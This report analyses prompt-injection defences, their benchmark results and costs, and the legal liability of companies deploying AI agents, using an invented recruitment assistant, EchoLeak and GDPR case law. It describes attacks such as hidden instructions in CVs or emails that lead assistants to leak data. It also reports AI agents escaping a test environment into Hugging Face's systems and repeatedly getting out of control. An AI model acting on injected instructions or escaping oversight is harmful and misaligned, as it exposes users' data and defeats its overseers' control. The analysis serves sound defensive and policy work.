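AgentDyn's tasks require an agent to change its plans as it works. Tool Filter and CaMeL stopped nearly every attack on AgentDyn, but agents using them completed none of the tasks. CaMeL also did much worse on DTap, where an AI attacker wrote the attacks, than on AgentDojo. Employers therefore cannot assume that a defence will perform as well on their own systems as it did on a benchmark.

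RATION gave the best balance, although many of its developers work for Perplexity, which sells AI agents. Most of the improvement came from conventional limits, not the thresholds. In the telecoms part of DTap, limits taken from the user's request cut the attack success rate from 42.3% to 14.7%, and the list of tools cut it to 6.4%. The thresholds did not reduce it further, but they did help on AgentDyn. When attackers adapted to RATION, their success rate in the telecoms tasks reached 15.7%. They mainly exploited the descriptions of the agent's tools, and protecting those descriptions cut the rate to 1.2%.

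The thresholds count actions and tokens, not harm. A message counts as one action whether it contains one interview date or 10,000 applicants' files. The employer would have to add its own measure, such as the number of files leaving the system, and set a limit for it.

### Scoring controls by cost

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) rates the cost of each control from 1 to 4, based on the engineering work, equipment, upkeep and disruption it involves. Marking off untrusted text is rated 1, while requiring a person to approve important actions is rated 4 because it needs staff for as long as the system runs.

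They also score how easy each attack is, using part of a standard scale for software flaws. In their example, an assistant for a hospital, the attacker has to gain access to the assistant and then make the injection work. The attack is only as easy as the harder of the two stages:

ease of attack = min(ease of access, ease of injection)

Without controls, both stages score 3.89. Tightening access throughout the system lowers the attack's score to 1.62, and adding human approval does not lower it further. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this "double-paying" for protection, though they accept that a hospital may want human approval for other reasons.

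The same method gives a different answer for the employer's hiring assistant, whose score would improve with a control that does not improve the hospital's. Anyone can send a CV, so access stays at 3.89 and the employer has to make the injection harder. Technical safeguards lower the score to 2.22, and human approval then lowers it to 1.62.

The scores are judgements based on similar software flaws, not measured attack success rates. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that marking off untrusted text is enough to make an injection difficult, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke a defence of that kind. Nagaraja and Bahsi's approach can help an employer notice that it is strengthening the wrong stage, but it cannot show whether the remaining risk is below a ceiling.

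### The calculation for the recruitment assistant

The figures in this calculation are invented. The employer expects 100 attempts a year to steal applicants' data. It assumes that 1% succeed, which is the upper bound that 300 trials with no successful attack would support. It also assumes that each success does $200,000 of harm. The expected loss is 100 × 1% × $200,000, or $200,000 a year.

Control A is human confirmation, in which a recruiter spends about a minute on each of the 100,000 applications. It costs $90,000 a year and prevents 80% of the thefts, which saves $160,000. The Hand formula requires this control because it saves more than it costs.

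Control B, a design that isolates untrusted text, costs $150,000 a year, including the value of any tasks the assistant can no longer do. It prevents 90% of the thefts that remain after control A. The expected loss from those thefts is $40,000, so control B saves $36,000. The formula does not require it because it costs more than it saves.

| Controls | Cost per year | Thefts and loss per year at 1% | Thefts and loss per year at 10% |
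|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1 / $200,000 | 10 / $2,000,000 |
| Human confirmation | $90,000 | 0.2 / $40,000 | 2 / $400,000 |
| Isolating design | $150,000 | 0.1 / $20,000 | 1 / $200,000 |
| Both | $240,000 | 0.02 / $4,000 | 0.2 / $40,000 |

The employer's written criterion does not allow it to stop at human confirmation, even though the Hand formula does. Human confirmation alone leaves 0.2 thefts a year, twice the ceiling of 0.1, while both controls together leave 0.02.

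The EU's AI Act may also require the isolating design, because it is technically feasible and Article 9(5) does not mention cost. Under an ALARP reading (as low as reasonably practicable), this requirement is less certain because the design costs about 4.2 times what it saves. That might be grossly disproportionate for a small risk but not for one near the upper limit.

If 10% of attacks succeed, adding the isolating design to human confirmation saves a further $360,000, and the Hand formula requires the design too. Even with both controls, though, 0.2 thefts a year would remain, so the employer would still exceed its ceiling.

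With human confirmation in place, the isolating design pays for itself once the attack success rate exceeds about 4.2%:

$150,000 ÷ (100 × $200,000 × 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2%

About 72 trials without a successful attack would put the 95% upper bound at that level, far fewer than the 3,000 needed to show a rate below 0.1%. So the employer may be able to make the Hand formula comparison long before it can show that it meets its own criterion. But both conclusions depend on the test resembling real use, because the same model's attack success rate can vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts, as in VentureBeat's figures.

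The estimate for human confirmation matters just as much. If recruiters caught only 13.6% of thefts, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, confirmation would save $27,200 and the formula would no longer require it. The formula would instead require the isolating design, which alone would save $180,000 and cost $150,000. The 80% estimate may be very optimistic, because recruiters would check 100,000 similar applications a year, and the testers became less careful during that kind of repetitive work.

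The order in which the employer adds controls can also change where it stops. If it already had the isolating design, adding human confirmation would cost $90,000 and prevent only another $16,000 of harm. Two employers facing the same risk could therefore use calculations to justify stopping at different controls. How much protection the applicants get depends on the legal test and on an attack success rate that nobody knows well.

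### Deciding not to deploy

If the assistant cannot meet the criterion, the employer has to change the assistant's job or stop using it. Suppose the assistant saves $300,000 a year in recruiters' time (also invented) and 10% of attacks succeed. With both controls, the employer spends $240,000 and expects a further $40,000 of harm, so it still gains $20,000 a year from using the assistant. But this leaves twice as many thefts as the criterion allows, and the criterion is of little use if the employer abandons it whenever the assistant makes a small profit.

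Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on securing it. Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here α is how widely the firm uses AI, d is its security spending, θ is the AI's capability, μ is how well prepared the firm is to benefit from AI, and λ is the severity of a breach. The first two terms are the benefits of using AI minus the cost of reorganising work around it. The third is the probability of a breach multiplied by the damage. Damage rises with capability because Choi assumes firms give more capable systems wider access.

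When λθ is greater than 1 and the firm spends the best amount on security, the most profitable level of use is

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

or zero if the result is negative. With λ = 4 and μ = 3, for example, the best level of use is 1 when capability is 1. It falls to 0 when capability reaches 4 and returns to 1 when capability reaches 9. A better model can therefore make it rational for a firm to use AI less, or not at all, until the benefits outgrow the added risk.

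This result is theoretical and assumes that access grows with capability. Choi notes that the effect weakens or disappears if the firm can use a more capable system without giving it more access. In the model, deployment also benefits society less than it benefits the firm when other people bear part of the loss. An employer that ignores applicants' losses will use the assistant too widely.

The employer can often restrict the assistant instead of abandoning it. If the assistant only ranks CVs and cannot open other files or send messages, an attacker has almost no way to steal data with it, and the employer keeps much of the saving. Hidden text in a CV could still distort the ranking. If it moves candidates up the list more often than the employer's criterion allows, the employer could limit the assistant to extracting qualifications, which recruiters would check and compare themselves.

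### Signs of a bad stopping decision

Some reasons for stopping are poor ones because they would apply at any point. One is that no complete fix exists, which was true before the employer added its first control and will still be true after its tenth. Another is that the employer has already spent a lot on security. The decision should depend instead on how much harm the next control would prevent and at what cost. An employer should also price a simpler version of an expensive control before rejecting it. For example, an employer that decides against a $150,000 redesign should still find out what it would cost just to restrict the assistant's access to files.

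The employer may also be counting on protection it does not have. If recruiters approve nearly every request, the employer should plant harmless fake attacks and see how many they catch. It should also check whether its controls fail together. A message that looks ordinary enough to fool a recruiter may also get past the isolating design, because it contains only information the design allows. If the design stopped just half of the thefts that got past human confirmation, the two controls would leave 0.1 thefts a year instead of 0.02, and the employer would have no margin left.

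A decision to stop also needs a condition for reopening it. OpenAI advises companies to record clear triggers for reviewing an agent's security again. Obvious triggers include a new model or tool, and others can be taken from the calculation. An employer that rejects the isolating design because of its cost could commit to reconsidering it if the price falls below $36,000 a year, or if a test finds an attack success rate above 4.2%.

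## How the decision is judged after a failure

A company has only tests and estimates when it decides how much risk to accept, but an investigator or judge examines that decision knowing that an attack succeeded. Suppose a hostile CV gets the invented employer's assistant to send one applicant's file to another applicant. The leak alone does not prove carelessness, since even an employer that stays within its ceiling of 0.1 thefts a year can expect one eventually. The investigator has to find out what the employer knew before the attack, what it did about the risk and why it did no more.

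### The decision record

People remember a decision differently once they know how it turned out, so documents from before the attack are the best evidence.

| Record | What an investigator can check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The acceptability criterion and its date | Whether the employer set its limit before seeing the results | Someone relaxed the limit just before launch |
| Tests | The version tested, the attackers' skill and access, and the result of every run | Only the last clean run survives |
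| Rejected controls | The price, the expected benefit and the reason for saying no | The reason would justify rejecting any control |
| Approval | Who accepted the risk, and whether they had the authority and the facts | Nobody signed, or the signatory never saw the test results |
| Monitoring | Alarms, earlier incidents and the response to each | Alarms that nobody investigated |

A criterion in a file that anyone can edit is weak evidence of what the employer believed a year earlier. The employer can store the criterion in a system that logs every change, or give its auditor a copy.

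The reasons for rejecting a control need enough detail for someone else to check them. In the earlier calculation, the employer rejected the isolating design because human confirmation would already prevent 80% of thefts. An investigator would ask where the 80% came from. The decision would look careful if the employer had planted fake attacks and recruiters had caught four out of five, but it would have little support if somebody had guessed the figure.

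The record can also hurt the employer, because it shows that by relying on human confirmation alone, the employer accepted twice as many expected thefts as its own ceiling allowed. American courts generally treat a breach of a company's own rules as evidence of carelessness, not as proof, partly because automatic liability would discourage companies from setting strict rules. Even so, the employer would have to explain why it ran a risk it had called unacceptable. Its position would be stronger if it had added the design, or had raised the ceiling before launch and written down why.

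Investigators also need to reconstruct the attack, so the employer should keep the text the model received, the model's version, the actions it attempted and the permission software's response to each. Running the same CV again may not reproduce the leak, and the vendor may have retired that version of the model. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months, but a victim may not sue until years later. Keeping logs longer also carries a risk, because attackers could steal the CVs in them.

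### Appropriate security under the GDPR

In the EU, a leak of applicants' files falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 32 applies to the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and to any processor that handles the data on its behalf. The employer is a controller, and a vendor that runs the assistant for it is normally a processor. Both must provide "a level of security appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the purpose of the processing and the likelihood and severity of harm. The article suggests measures that include regularly testing whether the security works.

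The leading case is C-340/21, which *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) describes as the first judgment specifically about these requirements. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided it after a break-in at Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. The judgment, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), recounts that the attack led to the publication of data on more than six million people in 2019. Several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone might misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. A court in Sofia rejected her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures.

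The CJEU held that a break-in by outsiders does not by itself show that security was inappropriate. The GDPR sets up a system to manage risk, not eliminate it. The court added that it would make no sense to let controllers prove their measures were appropriate if every breach proved the opposite. An employer can therefore defend itself even if it used a technology nobody can fully secure.

But the CJEU ruled that the employer, as the controller, has to prove that its security was appropriate, including when a victim claims damages. In an American negligence case, the burden of proof is on the victim. If experts for the two sides were equally convincing about whether the employer's filter was good enough, the applicant would therefore win that point in Dublin but not in Chicago.

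National courts must examine the security in two stages. They first identify the risks of a breach and how likely and severe each one was, then decide whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. The court must look beyond the employer's policies to how the employer applied its measures and what effect they had in practice. It cannot treat an expert's report as always necessary, or as sufficient on its own. A recent review by an independent public authority may make an expert unnecessary. If an assistant's vendor replaces the model every few months, a review from the previous year might be too old.

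It is less clear how strict the test is. The judges wrote that the measures should aim to prevent breaches "in so far as it is at all possible", which sounds close to requiring every feasible precaution. But they also told national courts to consider cost in the second stage, and Article 32 expressly mentions cost. A court should therefore accept that an employer may reject some controls as too expensive, though the employer would have to show its figures.

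An attacker's involvement does not automatically excuse the controller. To escape liability, the controller must prove that no failure of its own caused the damage. For example, an employer that doesn't check CVs for hidden text may have broken Article 32, but if the attack that succeeded used ordinary visible text, that check would not have stopped it. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023), a victim's fear of misuse can itself count as damage, even before any fraud occurs, but a national court must check that the fear is well founded.

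Manipulated rankings fit less well. Article 32 also covers unlawful alteration of personal data, so an applicant could argue that a rival's hidden text altered the scores. The Bulgarian case concerned published data, so it offers little guidance on that argument.

### When software is a defective product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will soon give some victims another route to compensation. It treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to apply to older products. Under the new directive, a manufacturer is liable for the damage its defective product causes, even if it was careful. A company that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

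A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". Courts consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the effect of products connected to it, and cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. Publicity about prompt attacks may lower what people actually expect of AI products, but a court could still decide that they are entitled to expect more, for instance that an assistant will not delete their files because of instructions in a stranger's email.

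It can also matter whether the court judges the product as it was at the time of sale or later. A manufacturer that can still update its software keeps control of it, so the relevant date may be long after the sale. Such a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later if its software or a missing security update caused the defect. Recital 31, in the introduction to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, also states that missing updates can make a manufacturer liable. However, releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

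Victims normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once a claim is plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The victim's expert could therefore see a vendor's test results and its reasons for rejecting controls. If the vendor fails to disclose them, the court must presume that the product was defective.

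The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. In technically complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Victims of prompt attacks will have few mandatory requirements to cite at first, because the AI Act's high-risk rules and most of the Cyber Resilience Act do not apply until December 2027.

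A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defence. A vendor cannot use it just because prompt injection has no complete fix, since the defect must have been undiscoverable and researchers have described this weakness for years. The defence might succeed if the attack relied on something that no one could have found at the time. The draft standard prEN 18228 uses "state of the art" differently, to mean generally accepted practice. One new research paper may not change accepted practice, but it could defeat the defence by showing that the defect was discoverable. Member states may keep existing laws that deny the defence, or deny it for particular kinds of product.

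An attacker's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the manufacturer cannot exclude that liability by contract. These rules are generous to victims, but only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. A thief who copies a CV does not destroy or corrupt it, and a lost interview is not a listed harm, so most applicants would have to rely on the GDPR or national law. The directive would be more useful to someone whose AI agent read a hostile web page and deleted their family photographs.

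### The investigations of OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities at the time. The failure was serious but was not a prompt attack, since no attacker had written instructions to hijack the models. It is relevant here because US officials are investigating whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and they are relying mainly on laws that predate AI systems like these.

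On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told it to preserve 11 categories of material, warned that a court could punish it for losing evidence, and asked it to stop that kind of testing until it could show that it had control. They also argued that OpenAI had been warned, citing press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The letter is an accusation based largely on public reports, so it does not establish what OpenAI knew.

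Alabama followed on 20 August with a subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) gave OpenAI until 14 September to answer 16 requests. Investigators asked for a description of every safety measure in the test, the policies for testing safely, records of similar incidents, and the names of staff who had raised concerns. They also asked for every earlier version of each document. If OpenAI had destroyed any, it had to state who destroyed them, when and why.

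The requests about staff concerns would probably cover an email in which an engineer asked for a safeguard and a manager refused it, even though the requests do not mention rejected controls or an acceptability criterion. A company that does not record why it rejected a control may therefore leave investigators with only the engineer's side of the argument.

California announced its own investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on 30 September (Dempsey, *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*). It sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of unfair and unlawful business practices, both for failing to stop the intrusion and for deceiving the public about it and similar incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents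 more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

California has sued OpenAI and wants a court to order changes at the company, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). Other developers have disclosed incidents too, so OpenAI's objection has some basis, but it does not show whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

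An official confirmed in September that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to the Associated Press (*FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal document demands of more than 50 pages each. The FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026, *Scoop*). It plans to make senior executives testify. Delaware's Department of Justice has also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to a 2 November report (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

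California's case is the furthest along, but it is less than three weeks old and its allegations are unproven. The Alabama, Delaware and FTC investigators were still gathering evidence as of the latest public reports.

The officials are using consumer protection law in two ways. They can argue that weak safeguards were unfair to the public, which requires some view of how much security was enough. Or they can argue that the company misled people about its safeguards, which only requires comparing its statements with its records. The second argument is often easier. The FTC's unfairness test, for example, requires substantial injury to consumers, and the direct victim in July was another company.

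A vendor of a hiring assistant could face the same choice of arguments. If it advertises that its product "stops prompt injection" but 2% of attacks succeed in its own tests, an investigator can challenge the claim without deciding whether 2% is acceptable. If the vendor had instead published the 2% figure and its test conditions, the dispute would be about whether its security was reasonable.

### EchoLeak under American and European law

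EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a better test of how these laws would treat a prompt attack. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee and get them past Microsoft's filter for such attacks. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the assistant might read the email along with the company's files and put confidential information into a link that sent it to the attacker. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers that May and said it knew of no customers who had been harmed.

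A negligence claim would fail immediately because there is no known victim. But if an attacker had used the flaw to steal employees' personal files from an American company, Microsoft could hardly have argued that the danger was unforeseeable. In August 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger had published a different attack in which a malicious email or document got Copilot to leak personal information.

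The claimants would also have to name a precaution that Microsoft should have taken. They could propose stopping Copilot from sending anything to an outside address when its answer draws on an outsider's email. This would block many differently worded attacks, and would probably reduce Copilot's usefulness less than keeping it away from email altogether. Microsoft could reply that it already had a filter and restrictions on outside links, and that the attack worked only by getting past several defences. That would make this a closer case than *Wyndham*. The claimants would have a reasonable cost-benefit argument, but they could still lose in a state that recognises no duty to protect data.

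The date of the theft would matter a lot. In December 2024, Microsoft could have argued that it did not know about this particular route. By March 2025 it had the researchers' report, so the court would ask why Microsoft had not fixed the flaw and whether it could have switched off the vulnerable feature while it worked on a fix. The FTC could ask the same questions before any theft occurred.

Under the GDPR, employees of a European company could sue their employer as the controller. The employer would have to prove that its security was appropriate, even though it could not have fixed Copilot itself. It would have a good defence against a flaw nobody had reported to it if it had assessed the risk and let Copilot reach only the files each employee needed, but it would probably lose if it had connected Copilot to a shared drive where everyone could open the personnel files. Microsoft, as a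 processor, would have its own duty under Article 32, and its filter would count in its favour only to the extent that it worked.

The new Product Liability Directive would not help these employees, because Copilot went on sale before December 2026 and the directive does not cover leaks. The result might be different if a similar flaw in a future product destroyed someone's private data. The manufacturer could not blame the attacker. The state-of-the-art defence would also be difficult to use if outside researchers had found the flaw with the knowledge available at the time, because their discovery would be strong evidence that the manufacturer could have found it too.

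### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others considered similar evidence after a flood had happened, and most found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Instructions meant to counteract hindsight made no significant difference.

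A breach is still evidence of carelessness, but how strongly it suggests that a company was careless depends on how common careless companies are. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 employers are careful and expect 0.1 thefts a year each, while the other 100 are careless and expect one a year each. In a typical year, about 86 careful employers and 63 careless ones would suffer at least one theft. A theft would therefore raise the chance that a given employer was careless from 10% to about 42%, but most employers investigated after a theft would still be careful.

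Hindsight bias is especially likely with prompt attacks because once the court has seen the wording that worked, a filter that would have caught it looks obvious and easy to add. Before the attack, the employer had to defend against every possible wording, and an attacker blocked by that filter might have rephrased the message. A judge can therefore ask the claimant's expert to test the proposed filter against many attacks, including new ones written to defeat it, and to count the legitimate CVs it would have blocked. A restriction on file access would do well in such a test.

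The judge can also withhold how the attack worked until the experts have given a first opinion. They could receive the system's design, the employer's tests and the research published up to that date, then list the controls they would have added and what each would have cost. An expert is far more persuasive when naming the missing control at this stage than after reading the hostile CV. Experts who have not heard about a famous attack may be hard to find, but few will know the details of a leak at one employer.

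Rules of evidence also provide some protection. In American federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a company's later repair to prove that it was negligent or that its product was defective. This avoids punishing companies for fixing a flaw quickly. The judge may still allow the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that the repair was possible if the company denies it. In Europe, by contrast, the new Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider recalls and other safety measures when they decide whether a product was defective. Under the directive's introduction, such a measure should not by itself create a presumption of a defect.

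## Who should decide

A company has usually decided on its own how much risk to accept before a judge or regulator examines a failed system. Under the EU's AI Act, the vendor of the hiring assistant tests the product, chooses the acceptable level of risk and concludes that the product passes. If the vendor is wrong, much of the harm falls on applicants. This arrangement conflates the questions of who estimates the risk, who sets the acceptable level and who bears the loss.

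Estimating the risk is mostly technical work: engineers can run 3,000 hostile CVs through the assistant and calculate an upper bound on the attack success rate. No test can show whether one theft in ten years is too many, because that depends on how much people value privacy, cheap hiring and a quick reply. Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote a European Commission paper from 2000 that calls judging the acceptable level of risk for society "an eminently political responsibility". Law, contracts and insurance determine who bears the loss. This affects both the risk estimate and the decision about what is acceptable, since a company that will pay for a theft has more reason to look for weaknesses.

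A reason to give someone one of these jobs may not justify giving them another. The vendor knows its software better than anyone, so it should probably run many of the tests, but that knowledge does not qualify it to decide how many applicants may have their files stolen.

### Companies

Companies can see how their systems are built, change them within days and test them as often as they like. A regulator estimating the risk from the hiring assistant would need the vendor's help just to learn which tools the assistant can use. Any workable scheme therefore leaves a lot of the work to companies.

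They also profit from accepting risks that fall on other people. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, to keep up with OpenAI. They concede that Google may have been too cautious before, but they object that it changed its level of risk for commercial reasons when the public also had an interest in the decision.

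Some companies may not be considering the risks at all. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 more drawn at random from the next 900. It used 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, to check whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A language model classified the relevant passages, and people reviewed the result for every company and risk.

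Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. For the largest 1,000, the estimate was 62% (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Security vulnerabilities in AI systems, the category closest to prompt attacks, appeared in the documents of 15% of the top 100 and an estimated 2.4% of the top 1,000 (confidence interval 1.5% to 6.4%). The 2.4% estimate is uncertain because the weighting implies that only one company in the random sample mentioned the risk.

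A company that doesn't mention a risk in public may still be managing it, and one that publishes a statement may not act on it. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks and 68 acknowledged a specific risk, but they rarely gave enough detail for Saeri and colleagues to work out which risk a measure addressed. The study also leaves out developers that are not listed on a stock exchange. Its findings are better evidence that outsiders cannot check companies' judgement than that the judgement is bad.

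More disclosure would help with that. Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. They point to a British rule that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, after which those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. Prompt attacks are harder to report on because they have no standard unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide. An attack success rate depends on the attackers and the number of attempts, so someone would have to write a common test for companies to use.

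### Standards bodies

Standards committees are an obvious choice to design a shared test for prompt attacks, because their members understand the technology. Such a test would let an employer compare two hiring assistants. Deciding what result is good enough is harder for a committee, because that is partly a political judgement. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that harmonised standards are supposed to stay technical and leave political judgements to others. But the AI Act uses them to protect fundamental rights, where technical and political judgements are hard to separate.

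The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) concludes that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to decide questions about rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino share these doubts, noting that technology industry insiders typically make up the committees. Charities and consumer groups may join, but they often fail to meet the conditions for membership, struggle to pay for years of meetings and have little influence as members.

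Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It argued that "a few large companies" dominated the committee writing the AI Act's standards. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and consultants to name their clients.

The European Commission answered in February 2026 that standard-setting is a private activity, "market driven and consensus-based". Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, but they do not draft the standards. The Commission said it had no record of the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is some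 evidence that industry does not dominate the committee, but the "independents" may include consultants with industry clients, and the campaigners wanted the committee to disclose those ties.

The Commission had better evidence of outside influence on the work most relevant here. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group responsible for the draft on risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and Equinet, a network of public equality bodies, takes part in the drafting. The EU pays for some of this participation. It gives the consumer association ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, for work in all fields, not only AI. Job applicants have no organisation of their own, but unions and equality bodies come reasonably close to representing them.

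The Commission refused to open up the drafting process, arguing that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it and that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. This is a weak answer to the campaigners, because by the time a standard has legal effect, the committee has already made the choices that the public might want to dispute. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, noted in a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the EU's highest court had required access to finished standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants.

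The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the committee and reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how. The decision does not settle whether a private committee should decide how much risk applicants bear.

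One criterion in the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards is that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. The draft on risk management lets each provider set its own acceptable level of risk, so a strict reviewer might send it back and ask for a figure. If the committee supplied one, it would be making the political decision that its critics say it has no right to make.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest a solution they call "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and people with a legitimate claim to decide would make the value judgements locally. For the hiring assistant, the committee would specify how to attack it and what to publish, and the vendor would report the results. This uses the committee's expertise and limits the vendor's freedom to make the value judgements alone.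 It is less clear who the local decision-makers would be. If the employer decides, the conflict of interest only moves from the vendor to its customer. A works council, which represents employees in some European countries, would be more independent, but it would not represent most applicants, because they never become employees.

### Regulators

A public authority can claim to act for everyone affected, and voters can ultimately replace the politicians who oversee it. The authority can also see a whole market. An employer with one manipulated ranking a year may ignore it, but an authority that inspects the vendor would see all 200 across the vendor's customers.

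Regulators have found it hard to name an acceptable level of risk. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency read a court ruling on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, as requiring it to determine an acceptable risk from such emissions. The agency surveyed the standards that other bodies used and concluded that no fixed level suited every case. Whether people would accept a risk also depended on how certain and reversible the harm was, whether they had chosen the risk, whether anyone compensated them and what the alternatives were.

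This is an argument against one limit for all AI systems, but an authority could still set a limit for a single use, such as hiring software. The authority would know roughly how many people apply for jobs, what their files contain and what the software needs to do.

Regulators' slowness and lack of information are harder problems. The EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and NIST still hasn't published its overlays for AI agents. Regulators can also act quickly and badly, as the secret standard behind the export controls on Anthropic showed. But an authority can demand test results that it couldn't produce itself, and the European Commission has shown that it can judge technical work. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their scope and the level of detail in their requirements. The Commission also decided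 that an existing international standard for managing AI didn't suit its purpose, partly because the standard used "risk" in a different sense from the AI Act.

Article 41 of the AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the harmonised standards are inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but it said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. Common specifications could include a limit on risk for hiring software, and an institution answerable to the European Parliament would then have set that limit.

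### Courts

Judges have no product to sell or launch date to meet. Unlike the others on the list, they have to hear individual applicants, including people a company has harmed. They can order the company to hand over its test results and can find, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that an entire industry took too few precautions.

Courts act only after somebody sues, and they hear few of the cases that matter. If 1,000 employers each suffer 0.1 thefts a year and 5% of thefts end in a judgment (the number of employers and the 5% are invented), courts would decide five cases a year, each about a different system. They would decide almost no cases about manipulated rankings, because the victims do not know they have been harmed.

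Legal scholars have also questioned whether judges can weigh the costs and benefits of a complicated design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take this criticism seriously, along with the complaint that judges use the "reasonable person" to disguise their own preferences. But they note that courts at least have the constitutional authority to trade one person's interests against another's, and ask how technologists can be expected to make such trade-offs before a product is in use.

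The criticism is stronger against judges who set a level of risk than against judges who review how a company set its own. A court can see that a company relaxed its limit a week before launch, or never restricted access to files, without knowing the ideal attack success rate. Courts are therefore more useful for reviewing how others set the level than for setting it themselves.

### Insurers

An insurer that covers thefts has a reason to estimate them carefully because, unlike the vendor, it loses money if it guesses too low. It can compare thousands of customers, charge less for safer systems and refuse to cover unsafe ones. One new company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers up to $50 million of cover tied to a security audit.

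The insurance market is a long way from pricing prompt attacks well. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using documents available by May 2026. In 969 of the 1,430 combinations, insurers took no public position or the product was irrelevant. Of the other 461, insurers claimed to cover the threat in 52.7%, excluded it in 19.7% and were unclear in 27.5%. The coverage figure is based on what insurers advertise, so the share that would lead to a payment is probably smaller.

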